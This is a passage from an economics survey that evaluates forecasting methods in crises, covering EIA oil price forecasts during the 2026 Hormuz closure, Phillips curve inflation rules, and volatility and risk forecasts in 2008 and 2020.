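### How EIA revised its forecasts

EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026) explains how much the April forecasts depended on assumptions. To run its model at all, the agency had to assume how long the closure would last. It could only estimate how much production had stopped, and it had no precedent for the reopening. These are its forecasts of the average Brent price for the year:

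| Outlook | What EIA assumed or expected | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gulf output falls further in the coming weeks | $79 | |
| April | Price peaks in the second quarter | $96 | |
| May | Strait closed until late May | $95 | $79 |
| June | Shipments resume in the third quarter | about $95 | about $79 |
| July | Oil flows almost normal by the end of the year | $82 | $65 |
| August | Severe constraints through August | $87 | |
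| November | Most output outside Iran back by mid-2027 | $97 | $86 |

Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* (2026) reports the March and April figures. MarketScale's *EIA slashes oil price forecast 14% after U.S.-Iran deal* (2026) reports the July cuts, from which the June figures can be calculated.

EIA's April forecast for 2026 is almost the same as November's, but this was partly luck. In April EIA expected the price to average $114.60 in the second quarter, and it averaged about $103. EIA's April forecasts for later in the year were too low, which offset that error.

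A more accurate forecast of lost production would not have been enough to predict the oil price. In September, EIA forecast that Gulf producers would shut in about 5.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter and that Brent would average about $90 a barrel over the second half of the year (Oil & Gas Journal, *EIA sees Brent near $90/bbl in second-half 2026 amid Middle East disruptions*, 2026). In October the estimated loss was only 2.5 million barrels a day, yet the price reached $124. A model that predicted the price from lost production alone would have lowered its forecast, although the price rose. EIA attributes the high price to continued attacks on tankers, which made shipping scarce and expensive, and to inventories that had been falling for months.

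### Comparing forecasts made during the war

These outlooks allow a small comparison with no change, using the average price in the last complete month before each forecast:

| Forecast made | Period forecast | EIA | No change | Outcome | EIA's squared error | No-change squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | April–June | $114.60 | $103 | $103 | 135 | 0 |
| May | May–June | $106 | $117 | $96 | 100 | 441 |
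| August | July–September | $85 | $84 | $96 | 128 | 152 |

The April benchmark comes from Oil & Gas Journal, which gives EIA's estimate for March, and the May forecast comes from Institute for Energy Research (2026). EIA's relative MSFE is 0.61 over the three forecasts but 1.73 without the May forecast, so the apparently strong result for judgment in a supply crisis depends on that one forecast. Two of the three forecasts overlap in May and June, so they aren't separate tests, and July was already over when EIA made its August forecast.

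Judgment can add information to a forecast, as in May, when EIA assumed that the strait would begin to reopen in June and forecast a price below April's, while the no-change forecast stayed at the peak price. But in April, the same kind of reasoning had led EIA to forecast too high a peak.

The result also depends on which price the no-change forecast uses. The June average was $85, but the market price on July 1 was about $70. Brent averaged $96 in the third quarter, so the squared error of a no-change forecast is about 130 using the June average and about 690 using the July 1 price. The July 1 price was the worse forecast because it reflected a peace that didn't hold. EIA made much the same mistake, as its July forecast for 2026 implied an average of only about $72 for the second half of the year.

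A fuller comparison would include forecasts made by the other methods on the same dates. For the April forecast, that means futures prices from about April 7 for contracts covering the second quarter, the latest survey average, and a forecast from a VAR estimated only on data published by then. A survey from mid-March or a futures price from late April would reflect different information about the war, so the comparison would partly measure that difference in information.

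### Missing a war and forecasting during one

None of the methods could have forecast in January that the strait would close in February. Statistical models set future shocks to zero. Futures prices and judgmental forecasts can include a small chance of war, but if traders give a 5% chance to a price of $120 and 95% to $65, the best forecast under squared error is only about $68.

Forecasts from before the war count towards each method's overall record. But putting them in a "Hormuz crisis" group because of what happened later would bring back the forecaster's dilemma and favour anyone who always forecasts high oil prices. If forecasts are grouped by what people knew when they made them, those from January 2026 belong with forecasts from other peaceful months that were not followed by war.

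Forecasters knew from March onwards that the strait was closed, so it is fair to ask which method did best under those conditions, and the answer could be useful in the next disruption. Forecasts still need to be classified as made in a crisis or a reopening using only information available on the forecast date, such as the number of tankers that passed through the strait in the previous week. In early July, traffic was recovering and an agreement was in place, so forecasts made then belong to a reopening, even though the attacks soon started again. Forecasts made in August belong to a renewed disruption. Moving the July forecasts into the crisis group because they turned out to be much too low would again sort them by their outcome.

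## Inflation forecasts based on unemployment

In most of the earlier cases, researchers used the same data to find a change in the ranking of forecasts and to estimate its threshold. For US inflation, James Stock and Mark Watson published a rule in 2008, before the years that could best test it. The rule is that forecasts based on unemployment are more accurate than a good benchmark when unemployment is more than 1.5 percentage points above or below its normal level, and less accurate otherwise.

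### Unemployment against a moving trend

A *Phillips curve* relates inflation to unemployment. Low unemployment tends to push up wages and prices, while high unemployment holds them back. Forecasters often use it to predict the change in inflation:

$$\bar\pi_{t+4} - \pi_t = \mu + \sum_j \alpha_j\,\Delta\pi_{t-j} + \sum_j \beta_j\,u_{t-j} + v_{t+4}$$

Here $\bar\pi_{t+4}$ is average inflation over the next four quarters, $\pi_t$ is the latest quarter's inflation and $u$ is the unemployment rate. The β coefficients should sum to a negative number. If they sum to −0.3 and unemployment is three points above normal, the model lowers its inflation forecast by 0.9 points. This difference between actual and normal unemployment is the *unemployment gap*. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model adds supply shocks, such as changes in energy and import prices.

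The benchmark ignores unemployment. Stock and Watson's *unobserved components model with stochastic volatility* (UC-SV) splits inflation into a trend τ and temporary noise η:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The forecast for every horizon is the latest estimate of the trend. The variances of ε and η drift over time, and their ratio determines how quickly that estimate responds to new inflation figures. If both variances were constant and the trend's variance was half that of the noise, the forecaster would move the estimate halfway towards each new figure. If the trend's variance was a twentieth of the noise's, the forecaster would move it a fifth of the way.

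Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, compared 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to early 2008. These are RMSFEs relative to UC-SV for consumer prices, four quarters ahead:

| Forecast | 1968–76 | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2000 | 2001–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Triangle model | | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
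| Average of many Phillips curve forecasts | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Autoregression | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
| Inflation over the past four quarters | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Unemployment improved inflation forecasts until the early 1980s, but from 1993 the Phillips curve's mean squared forecast error was 64% higher than the benchmark's, and from 2001 it was 85% higher. These comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark. In 2001–2007 the autoregression did as badly as the Phillips curve, so a researcher who used the autoregression as the benchmark would have found a small gain from unemployment.

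Later work has not changed this average result much. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) notes that many researchers find forecasts based on unemployment little or no better than forecasts from past inflation alone. It adds that most find the relationship between unemployment and inflation changes shape or breaks down under certain conditions.

### Where the 1.5-point rule came from

Stock and Watson also asked readers to imagine learning that unemployment would jump by two percentage points next quarter. The formal evidence suggested ignoring this news, but they suspected that a practical forecaster would still lower the inflation forecast. They therefore looked for the conditions in which Phillips curves had forecast inflation well.

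Stock and Watson plotted the relative RMSFE against the unemployment gap and found that the Phillips curve did best at both extremes. They chose the 1.5-point threshold by inspecting this plot, without a formal test, and Odendahl and colleagues cite it as an example of an ad hoc threshold. Stock and Watson also tried the change in unemployment and the change in inflation as explanations, but found weaker patterns.

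The plot contains many quarters but few separate episodes. Stock and Watson name three periods when both of their main Phillips curve models did well: the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999. Only the last was a time of low unemployment, so there was very little evidence that the rule works in both directions. For the triangle model, the estimated advantage disappeared at the most negative gaps, where there were few observations. Each point also averages errors over 15 quarters, so neighbouring points mostly share the same data and add little independent evidence.

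A forecaster couldn't have used the plot directly either, because Stock and Watson measured normal unemployment with a filter that uses both earlier and later data. The gap for 1982, for example, depends partly on unemployment in later years. They write that the patterns "cannot yet be used to improve forecasts".

The rule does have a plausible explanation. Suppose a gap of g points changes inflation by βg over the next year. The benchmark ignores this effect, and the Phillips curve uses an estimate b in place of β. If estimating the rest of the model adds c to its MSFE, the expected loss differential is

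$$g^2\left[\beta^2 - (b-\beta)^2\right] - c$$

With β = b = −0.3 and c = 0.2, the Phillips curve is more accurate when the unemployment gap is larger than about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. When unemployment is near normal, the curve adds little information and still has estimation error.

But if the true effect shrinks to −0.1 while the model still uses −0.3, the term in brackets becomes negative. The Phillips curve forecast is then less accurate at every gap, and its disadvantage is greatest when the gap is largest. The rule therefore depends on the effect of unemployment staying reasonably stable.

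### Testing the rule in real time

Fuhrer and Olivei (2010) supported the rule soon after it appeared. In *The Role of Expectations and Output in the Inflation Process*, they found that a Phillips curve improved forecasts considerably when the gap exceeded 1.5 points. However, their data overlapped heavily with Stock and Watson's, and their benchmark was inflation over the past four quarters, which had usually been a less accurate forecast than UC-SV.

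Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2017), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, ran a more demanding test. They forecast inflation in consumer spending prices from 1969 to mid-2014, using the figures available at each date. They estimated every model on the latest 60 quarters and measured normal unemployment without future data. The benchmarks were inflation over the past four quarters and a moving-average model, which is related to UC-SV but simpler and had performed about as well.

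The Phillips curve's RMSFE for one-year-ahead forecasts was 6% higher than the moving-average model's over the whole period and 15% higher from 1984. Only the difference from 1984 was statistically significant.

They then applied Giacomini and White's test to see whether the differential depended on the state of the economy. They counted a gap as large if it exceeded 1.2 points, because their data couldn't pin down a threshold in each estimation window. These are the average loss differentials one year ahead, calculated from their regressions:

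| Benchmark and state | 1969–2014: other quarters | 1969–2014: in the state | 1984–2014: other quarters | 1984–2014: in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past four quarters; large gap | +0.16 | +0.66 | −0.19 | −0.73 |
| Past four quarters; recession | −0.13 | +2.64 | −0.39 | +0.47 |
| Moving-average model; large gap | −0.24 | −0.49 | −0.19 | −1.13 |
| Moving-average model; recession | −0.53 | +0.99 | −0.37 | −0.73 |

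Positive numbers favour the Phillips curve. Against the moving-average model, the result is the opposite of the rule. From 1984, the Phillips curve's disadvantage was about six times as large when the gap was large, and the difference between the two states was significant at the 5% level. Against the weaker benchmark, the full-period estimates go in the direction Fuhrer and Olivei found, but the difference is not significant.

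The evidence for recessions is better, but most of it is old. Over the whole period, the Phillips curve was more accurate than both benchmarks in recessions. The difference in relative accuracy between recessions and expansions was significant only against the weaker benchmark, at the 10% level. The largest gains came from forecasts made in 1975 and around the end of the 1981–82 recession. From 1984, the Phillips curve was less accurate than the moving-average model in recessions too.

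In the abstract of their 2015 draft, Dotsey and colleagues wrote that conditioning on the state of the economy sometimes significantly improved the Phillips curve's performance. Fossati (2017), in *Testing for State-Dependent Predictive Ability*, cited that draft as an example of a new empirical fact, that predictability varies across economic states. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, Dotsey and colleagues added that any improvement vanished after 1984.

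### Choosing with a recession probability

Forecasters don't have official recession dates in time, so Dotsey and colleagues also used the probability of a downturn from a survey of professional forecasters. For year-ahead forecasts over the full period, their estimated differential against the moving-average model was

$$-0.901 + 0.031\,p$$

where p is the probability in per cent. The Phillips curve is therefore the better choice when p exceeds about 29%.

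Forecasters know p when they make the forecast, but they could not have known the 29% cut-off at the time, because Dotsey and colleagues estimated it from the whole period. Their estimate for 1984–2014 is −0.345 − 0.003p, which is negative at every possible probability, so a forecaster who switched to the Phillips curve at 29% in those years would, on average, have made the forecasts worse.

One signal still worked after 1984. When unemployment had risen relative to normal over the previous year, Phillips curve forecasts at horizons of one year or more were more accurate than forecasts that used inflation over the past four quarters. They were not significantly more accurate than forecasts from the moving-average model, which a forecaster could also have used.

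### Weights that depend on expected accuracy

A forecaster can also change the weights on two forecasts over time. Stock and Watson tried the crudest version, which puts all the weight on whichever of UC-SV and the triangle model had the lower squared error over the past four quarters. Its RMSFEs relative to UC-SV were 1.02, 1.05 and 1.01 in the three periods from 1985, so always using UC-SV was slightly more accurate.

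*Conditionally optimal weights and forward-looking approaches to combining forecasts* (Gibbs and Vasnev, 2024) combines forecasts using weights based on how accurate each forecast is expected to be next, given current conditions. Each forecast's expected squared error is the square of its predictable bias plus the variance of the rest of its error. The weights minimize this sum for the combined forecast.

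Suppose, for example, that two inflation forecasts have independent errors with a variance of 1. In normal times neither is biased, so each gets a weight of one half. In a slump, the benchmark is predictably one point too high because it ignores unemployment. The best weight on the Phillips curve is then two thirds:

| Strategy in the slump | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 2.00 |
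| Phillips curve alone | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.75 |
| Two thirds on the Phillips curve | 0.67 |

Most of the gain in accuracy here comes from averaging the two forecasts, and changing the weights adds to it. Switching completely to the Phillips curve gives less accurate forecasts than equal weights, even though the Phillips curve is the more accurate of the two.

The 2017 version of *Conditionally Optimal Weights and Forward-Looking Approaches to Combining Forecasts* (Gibbs and Vasnev) explains why a bias might be predictable. Simple models usually forecast better than complex ones, so forecasters leave out information that could still help set the weights in a combined forecast. The 2024 version reports significant gains for inflation in real-time tests that combined models with professional surveys. This supports using economic conditions to set weights, but it isn't evidence for the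 1.5-point threshold. The method also requires predicting the bias, which is difficult if the effect of unemployment is changing.

### High unemployment after 2008

US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and stayed above 6.5% until the spring of 2014. If normal unemployment was about 5%, the actual rate was more than 1.5 points above normal for around five years. Forecasters could see this at the time, so the rule gave a clear signal to use the Phillips curve.

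Many economists expected inflation to fall sharply. Dotsey and colleagues quote a June 2010 Goldman Sachs forecast that core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would fall close to zero by late 2011. In one of Fuhrer and Olivei's simulations, inflation dropped well below zero even though the public fully understood the Federal Reserve's target. When Fuhrer and Olivei based expectations on surveys, which move slowly, inflation fell no lower than 0.7%.

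Core consumer price inflation fell from 1.8% at the end of 2009 to 0.6% in October 2010, as the Phillips curve usually predicts when unemployment is high. Contrary to that prediction, it then rose to 2.2% by the end of 2011, while unemployment was still 8.5%.

In Dotsey and colleagues' rolling estimates of the Phillips curve, the effect of unemployment on inflation weakened from about 2000 and then changed sign during the recession. High unemployment therefore raised the model's inflation forecasts, which were too high in the recovery. Some of the model's errors around the recession were still smaller than the benchmarks', but this doesn't support the idea that high unemployment lowers inflation.

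In a 2019 working paper, Ashley and Verbrugge described the regimes differently. They found that inflation falls sharply while unemployment is rising fast, but is unrelated to the unemployment gap once unemployment starts to fall. The relationship returns when unemployment drops below its natural rate. This fits 2009–2011 better than a rule based on the size of the gap, which treats a three-point gap the same in a collapse as in a recovery. They reported significant forecast improvements in some episodes. However, they proposed the three phases after seeing the slow recovery, so those years support their account less strongly than they count against the 1.5-point rule.

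The evidence against the rule also comes from few episodes. Large unemployment gaps made up only about a fifth of the quarters in Dotsey and colleagues' sample, which starts in 1984, and many of those quarters came from the one long slump after 2008. From 2015 to 2019, unemployment was within 1.5 points of most estimates of its normal rate and core inflation stayed near 2%, so those years could test only the part of the rule that favours the benchmark in quiet times.

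### The inflation surge of 2021–2023

The pandemic produced a far larger gap. This table uses official US unemployment and consumer price figures and assumes a normal unemployment rate of 4.5%:

| Forecast date | Unemployment | Gap | Inflation over the past year | Inflation over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 11.0% | +6.5 | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| December 2020 | 6.7% | +2.2 | 1.4% | 7.0% |
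| June 2021 | 5.9% | +1.4 | 5.4% | 9.1% |
| December 2021 | 3.9% | −0.6 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| June 2022 | 3.6% | −0.9 | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| December 2022 | 3.5% | −1.0 | 6.5% | 3.4% |

A simple Phillips curve forecast can be compared with a benchmark forecast equal to the past year's inflation. The Phillips curve subtracts 0.3 points from that benchmark for each point of the unemployment gap. The benchmark would have been more accurate at all six dates, because inflation rose when unemployment was high and fell when it was low. A forecaster following the 1.5-point rule would have used the Phillips curve at the first two dates. In June 2020, it would have forecast inflation of about −1.4%, but inflation turned out to be 5.4%.

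At the other four dates, the rule would have chosen the better of the two forecasts, but even that forecast could be far off. The benchmark missed by 3.7 points in June 2021 and by 6.1 points a year later. The 2022 choice also depends on the estimate of normal unemployment. If a statistical filter had put normal unemployment above 5.1% in June 2022, perhaps because of the 2020 spike, the rule would have favoured the Phillips curve then too.

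These calculations use an assumed slope and a simple benchmark, so they don't rank the models that forecasters estimated. But the direction of the result is fairly robust, because any Phillips curve that adjusted the same benchmark in the usual direction would have moved the forecast away from the outcome.

### A failed rule or a different shock

A Phillips curve can lose badly in one episode even if its slope is exactly right. Let s be the effect of everything else on inflation, such as a shortage of goods. The benchmark's error is then βg + s and the Phillips curve's error is s, so the loss differential is

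$$\beta^2 g^2 + 2\beta g s$$

For December 2020, with β = −0.3, the gap lowers inflation by 0.66 points, so the shock s must be about 6.3 to explain the actual rise. The first term is +0.4 and the second is −8.3. The Phillips curve is much less accurate here because a large inflationary shock happened to hit while unemployment was high. Over many episodes the second term would average out if such shocks were unrelated to the gap.

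Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard concluded in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early surge, while the tight labour market became more important later. If so, the surge in 2021 is weak evidence on whether unemployment affects inflation. It is still a reason not to choose a forecast using the gap alone, because forecasters could not tell from the gap that other shocks would dominate.

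The years after 2008 are stronger evidence against the rule itself. Weak demand had caused the high unemployment, and a Phillips curve should handle that situation best. Oil prices recovered strongly and raised overall inflation, but core inflation also rose in 2011 despite the large gap.

Before the energy shock of 2026, the rule would have favoured the benchmark, because US unemployment was about 4.5% in late 2025. Once the Strait of Hormuz closed, the triangle model could respond to energy prices directly, while UC-SV would respond only as higher inflation appeared in the data.

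Past results give some reason to include energy prices. When Stock and Watson removed the supply-shock variables from the triangle model, its relative RMSFE rose from 0.94 to 1.02 in 1977–1984 and from 1.11 to 1.34 in 2001–2007. But even with those variables, the model was less accurate than UC-SV in every period from 1985 on. Year-ahead forecasts made in spring 2026 can't be scored until the inflation figures for spring 2027 are published.

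## Volatility and risk forecasts in calm and turbulent markets

Forecasters can score a forecast of tomorrow's stock market volatility after a day, but a year-ahead inflation forecast only after a year, so financial data give far more observations of stress. The factor-model study of US recessions had 14 recession quarters, while the last four months of 2008 alone contain about 85 trading days. If too few observations were the only obstacle, daily data should settle whether the ranking of forecasts changes in a crisis.

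### Forecasting something nobody observes

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of an asset's return, given what people know beforehand. Its square is the variance, $\sigma_t^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r_t \mid \text{information at } t-1)$. Nobody can observe the variance, even afterwards, because each day has only one daily return. Researchers estimate it with either the squared daily return or the *realised variance*, which is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day. Realised variance is much more precise because a full trading day in New York has 78 five-minute intervals.

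The standard model is *GARCH* (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which updates the variance forecast after each day's return:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \omega + \alpha\,r_t^2 + \beta\,\sigma_t^2$$

Suppose ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, with returns in per cent. If today's variance is 1 and the market falls by 5%, tomorrow's variance forecast is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 = 2.92, so volatility rises from 1% to 1.7%. Forecasts for later dates gradually return to the long-run variance, which is 1 with these coefficients.

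Squared errors are an awkward way to score such forecasts, because variance can rise twentyfold in a crisis. Many studies use the *QLIKE* loss instead:

$$L(y, h) = \frac{y}{h} - \ln\frac{y}{h} - 1$$

where y is the measured variance and h the forecast. The loss is zero when they are equal and depends only on their ratio. As *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) notes, it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same proportion. Forecasting half the actual variance costs 0.31, and forecasting twice the actual variance costs 0.19.

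### Volatility models in the autumn of 2008

Brownlees, Engle and Kelly (2011), in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, asked whether the best model in ordinary times was still the best during the crisis. They compared GARCH with four variants in which a fall in prices can raise volatility more than an equal rise does. The simplest, TARCH, adds a term $\gamma r_t^2$ when the return $r_t$ is negative. They forecast the volatility of 18 share indices, nine industry indices and ten exchange rates, from one day to one month ahead, between 2001 and 2008, and examined September to December 2008 separately.

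These are the QLIKE losses for the S&P 500 index of US shares, measured against realised variance, from their *Online Appendix*:

| Model | One day: 2001–2008 | One day: autumn 2008 | One month: 2001–2008 | One month: autumn 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 0.273 | 0.344 | 0.414 | 1.630 |
| TARCH | 0.243 | 0.304 | 0.415 | 1.380 |
| EGARCH | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.413 | 1.954 |
| APARCH | 0.249 | 0.293 | 0.435 | 1.552 |
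| NGARCH | 0.244 | 0.314 | 0.432 | 1.697 |
| Variance of the past 60 days | 0.314 | 0.485 | 0.420 | 1.877 |

The one-day-ahead forecasts ranked the same in both columns, with EGARCH the most accurate, GARCH fifth and the 60-day variance last. Their losses rose only modestly, because a model that updates every day adjusts quickly to a turbulent market. One month ahead, the GARCH model's loss was about four times as large in the autumn as over the whole period. Even so, Brownlees and colleagues concluded that volatility should have stayed within risk managers' 1% confidence intervals up to a month ahead.

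The results for the other assets are similar. In the autumn of 2008, TARCH had the lowest average QLIKE loss for all three asset classes at all five horizons. Over 2001–2008 it was lowest or tied for lowest in 11 of these 15 comparisons, and within 0.4% of the lowest in the other four. Choosing TARCH on its average record would therefore also have worked well in the crisis. Estimating the models on shorter windows usually made the forecasts worse, in some cases by as much as 20%.

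Brownlees and colleagues fairly describe the ranking as largely unchanged, but EGARCH is an exception at the longest horizon. Its one-month forecasts of S&P 500 volatility had the lowest loss over the eight years, by a very small margin, but the highest in the autumn of 2008. EGARCH's loss was 42% higher than TARCH's that autumn, but would have been roughly 7% lower over the rest of the eight years. The ranking did reverse in this sample, though four months of month-ahead forecasts provide very little independent information.

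### Before and after March 2020

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compares 17 models on 50 shares, currencies and futures contracts, and divides the forecasts at the start of March 2020, when COVID-19 hit the markets. The benchmark is a version of the heterogeneous autoregression (HAR), which forecasts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Nine of the other models are neural networks already trained on large collections of other time series.

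The ranking was again mostly stable, except for three extended HAR models. They had the lowest QLIKE losses at every horizon before March 2020, but were among the least accurate of the 17 models at the daily and weekly horizons afterwards. These three models add measures of price jumps, upward and downward movements, and the precision of the volatility estimate. Brini attributes the reversal to greater noise in these added measures when volatility is high. This resembles the earlier example of a predictor whose share of signal and noise changes, except that here turbulence makes the predictors worse.

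However, splitting the sample by date doesn't cleanly separate calm markets from turbulent ones, because the later period runs to January 2026 and includes long calm stretches as well as the crash. The averages are also noisy. At the daily horizon, one of the extended models had an average loss 18% above the benchmark's over the whole period, but it was significantly less accurate on only 11 of the 50 assets.

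Kılıç (2026) reports an even steadier ranking in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*. A HAR model that switches between hidden regimes gave the best one-day forecasts of S&P 500 volatility in 18 or 19 of the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, depending on how much past data the models used. These years included at least one of the two great shocks of 2008 and 2020. Changing the loss function made no difference.

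Some of the figures are hard to believe, though. The best model at the monthly horizon was a long-memory model, in which old shocks fade very slowly. When it was estimated on all past data, its MSFE was 0.104 at one, five and 22 days ahead, while the HAR model's rose from 0.093 to 0.246. Forecasts normally get less accurate at longer horizons, so the longer forecasts may have used data from after the forecast date. The switching model's one-day MSFE was 45% below the HAR model's, which is also a very large gap compared with the few per cent between the better models in Brini's comparison. Until someone explains these figures, the results for 2008 are the better evidence of a stable ranking.

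Other forecasts improve relative to their rivals in turbulent markets. *Risk-Sensitive Specialist Routing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) tests a method that chooses among specialized models to forecast the volatility of exchange-traded funds. Compared with HAR and with whichever model had recently performed best, the method did relatively worse when volatility was low or moderate and better when it was high.

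### When the loss function changes the ranking

Two forecasts can swap places without any change in the market. Suppose the variance is 1 every day. One forecaster always predicts 0.5 and the other always predicts 1.6:

| Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The low forecast scores better on squared error because it differs from the actual variance by a smaller amount. The high forecast scores better on QLIKE, which depends on the ratio of forecast to actual variance, because it is 1.6 times the actual variance while the low forecast is half of it. A researcher who used squared error for calm years and QLIKE for a crisis would therefore see the ranking reverse only because the scoring method changed.

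Specialists recommend both losses because they give the lowest expected score to a forecaster who knows the true variance, even when the researcher's measure of that variance is noisy. But all real forecasts have errors, and the two losses penalize those errors differently.

The autumn of 2008 provides a real case. These are the losses for one-month forecasts of the S&P 500, again measured against realised variance:

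| Model | QLIKE | Rank | MSFE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARCH | 1.380 | 1 | 178.3 | 5 |
| APARCH | 1.552 | 2 | 164.6 | 3 |
| GARCH | 1.630 | 3 | 193.3 | 6 |
| NGARCH | 1.697 | 4 | 156.2 | 2 |
| Variance of the past 60 days | 1.877 | 5 | 176.2 | 4 |
| EGARCH | 1.954 | 6 | 147.6 | 1 |

EGARCH ranked last by QLIKE and first by squared error, for the same forecasts on the same days. This would happen if its forecasts were much too low while volatility was rising but didn't overshoot when it fell. QLIKE severely penalizes forecasts that are much too low, while squared error can penalize a large overshoot more.

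The disagreement also depends on the measure of variance. With squared daily returns in place of realised variance, EGARCH came last under both loss functions. Over a long sample the two measures should give the same ranking, so the conflict suggests that four months of data can establish little about month-ahead forecasts.

The weight of the crisis in an overall average also depends on the loss function. For one-day GARCH forecasts, the MSFE was 4.4 over the eight years and 102.6 in the autumn of 2008. Those four months, about 4% of the days, account for most of the total squared error. The QLIKE loss was 0.273 over the full period and only 0.344 in the autumn, so the autumn has little more influence on the QLIKE average than its share of the days.

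Brini similarly found that several of the neural networks had a lower MSFE than the HAR benchmark but a higher QLIKE loss, because they tended to forecast a lower variance.

### The model confidence set

With 17 models there are 136 pairs to compare, and some differences will look significant by chance. Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed the *model confidence set* in 2011 to address this problem. It contains the models that are statistically indistinguishable from the best one. In large samples, a 95% set includes the best model, or all the best models if several tie, with a probability of at least 95%.

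The procedure starts with every model and removes them one at a time. For model i, the researcher compares its average loss with the average over all the models still in the set:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar L_i - \bar L}{\text{standard error of }(\bar L_i - \bar L)}$$

The model with the largest $t_i$ looks worst. To judge whether that value is too large to be due to chance, the researcher resamples the data many times in blocks of consecutive days, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring days. If the models differ significantly, the researcher drops the worst one and repeats the test on the rest. When the differences are no longer significant, the remaining models form the set.

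A large set indicates weak evidence, like a wide confidence interval. In Brini's study, the set for most assets contained several quite different models. It also contained a simple average of the HAR benchmark and the best neural network for 98% to 100% of the assets, depending on the horizon. This average was as accurate as the best single model. As with oil prices, a forecaster could do well by averaging models without knowing in advance which would be most accurate.

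### A confidence set for each stress period

Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, build a separate confidence set for each regime. They group the days by the regime in force when the forecast was made, then run the elimination procedure on each group. In their simulations, ten methods were equally accurate on average, but their ranking reversed between two regimes. The ordinary set kept nearly all ten, while the conditional sets shrank as the differences in accuracy or the sample grew.

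They prefer this to running a joint test, such as Giacomini and White's, and then picking the method with the lower loss in each regime. In one simulation, the first method was clearly better in one regime and the second was very slightly better in the other. The joint test rejected 95% of the time, mostly because of the first regime. Picking the method with the lower loss then dropped the better method in the second regime in 40% of the samples, while a separate test of that regime rejected in only about 6%. But when each method was better in one regime by the same amount, the joint test had more power. In one such case, its power was 86%, against 66% for each separate test.

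Their application is to *expected shortfall*, the average return on the very worst days. It builds on *value at risk*, the return that only a small share p of days fall below:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{t+1} = E\left[\,r_{t+1} \mid r_{t+1} < \mathrm{VaR}_{t+1}\,\right]$$

If returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the value at risk for the worst 2.5% of days is −1.96% and the expected shortfall is −2.34%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international rules base banks' capital requirements for market risk on expected shortfall. No loss function can rank forecasts of expected shortfall on their own, so Bauer and Kazak score them jointly with forecasts of value at risk.

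The Basel rules also supply the regimes. They group risk factors by *liquidity horizon*, roughly the time a bank would need to get out of a position in a stressed market:

| Liquidity horizon | Examples of the stress variables |
|---|---|
| 10 days | Government bond yields, main exchange rates |
| 20 days | Expected share price volatility (the VIX index), prices of small companies' shares |
| 40 days | Credit spreads on corporate bonds, exchange rate volatility |
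| 60 days | Interest rate volatility, metal price volatility |
| 120 days | Credit spread volatility, food prices |

For each group, the stress period is the 252-day window when the risk factor was highest. Bauer and Kazak compared 20 methods on about 30 large US shares, starting with data from 2000 to 2014, and averaged the methods left in each set to forecast losses from 2015 to 2019. The methods included GARCH and EGARCH models, simulations from past returns, and models based on *extreme value theory*, which fit a separate distribution to the largest losses.

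The extreme value models were eliminated in every stress period and for every share. Choosing turbulent days would normally favour these models because they are conservative, so their elimination is fairly convincing. Which other models remained varied with the share, the forecast horizon and the stress variable. For forecasts ten days ahead, for instance, an EGARCH model often remained when its estimation window was 500 days but rarely when it was 1,000.

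Bauer and Kazak report that the average and stress sets differed drastically and that the average sets were smaller, but they name no method that survived on average and dropped out under stress. Lower statistical power in the stress windows could explain much of the difference. Fifteen years contain about 15 times as many days as a stress window, so the standard error in the window is nearly four times as large, even if the losses are no more variable. A method that is clearly inferior over the full period could easily stay in the stress set even if its relative accuracy hadn't changed. As with separate tests for expansions and recessions, a difference between the two sets doesn't establish that relative accuracy changed.

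The choice of stress period made little difference to most of the forecasts. For the typical share, methods chosen on the 20-day group's stress window gave one-day forecasts that differed by about 3% from those of methods chosen on all days. For the oil company Occidental Petroleum, however, choosing the method under stress reduced the average forecast loss from 2.31% to 1.63%. The forecasts for the first two groups were identical for every share, which suggests that those groups have the same stress window.

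An older method of combining forecasts, which relies on a joint test, gave expected losses about twice as large as Bauer and Kazak's method did. They think the older method overstated risk because it failed to remove poor models. But the size of the gap depends on how the covariances are estimated. For Bank of America, the older method forecast an average loss of 3.58% with one estimate and 1.64% with another, and the lower figure is the same as Bauer and Kazak's. They compare the size and steadiness of the forecasts, but a smaller or steadier forecast of losses isn't necessarily more accurate.

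### Regimes that an algorithm finds

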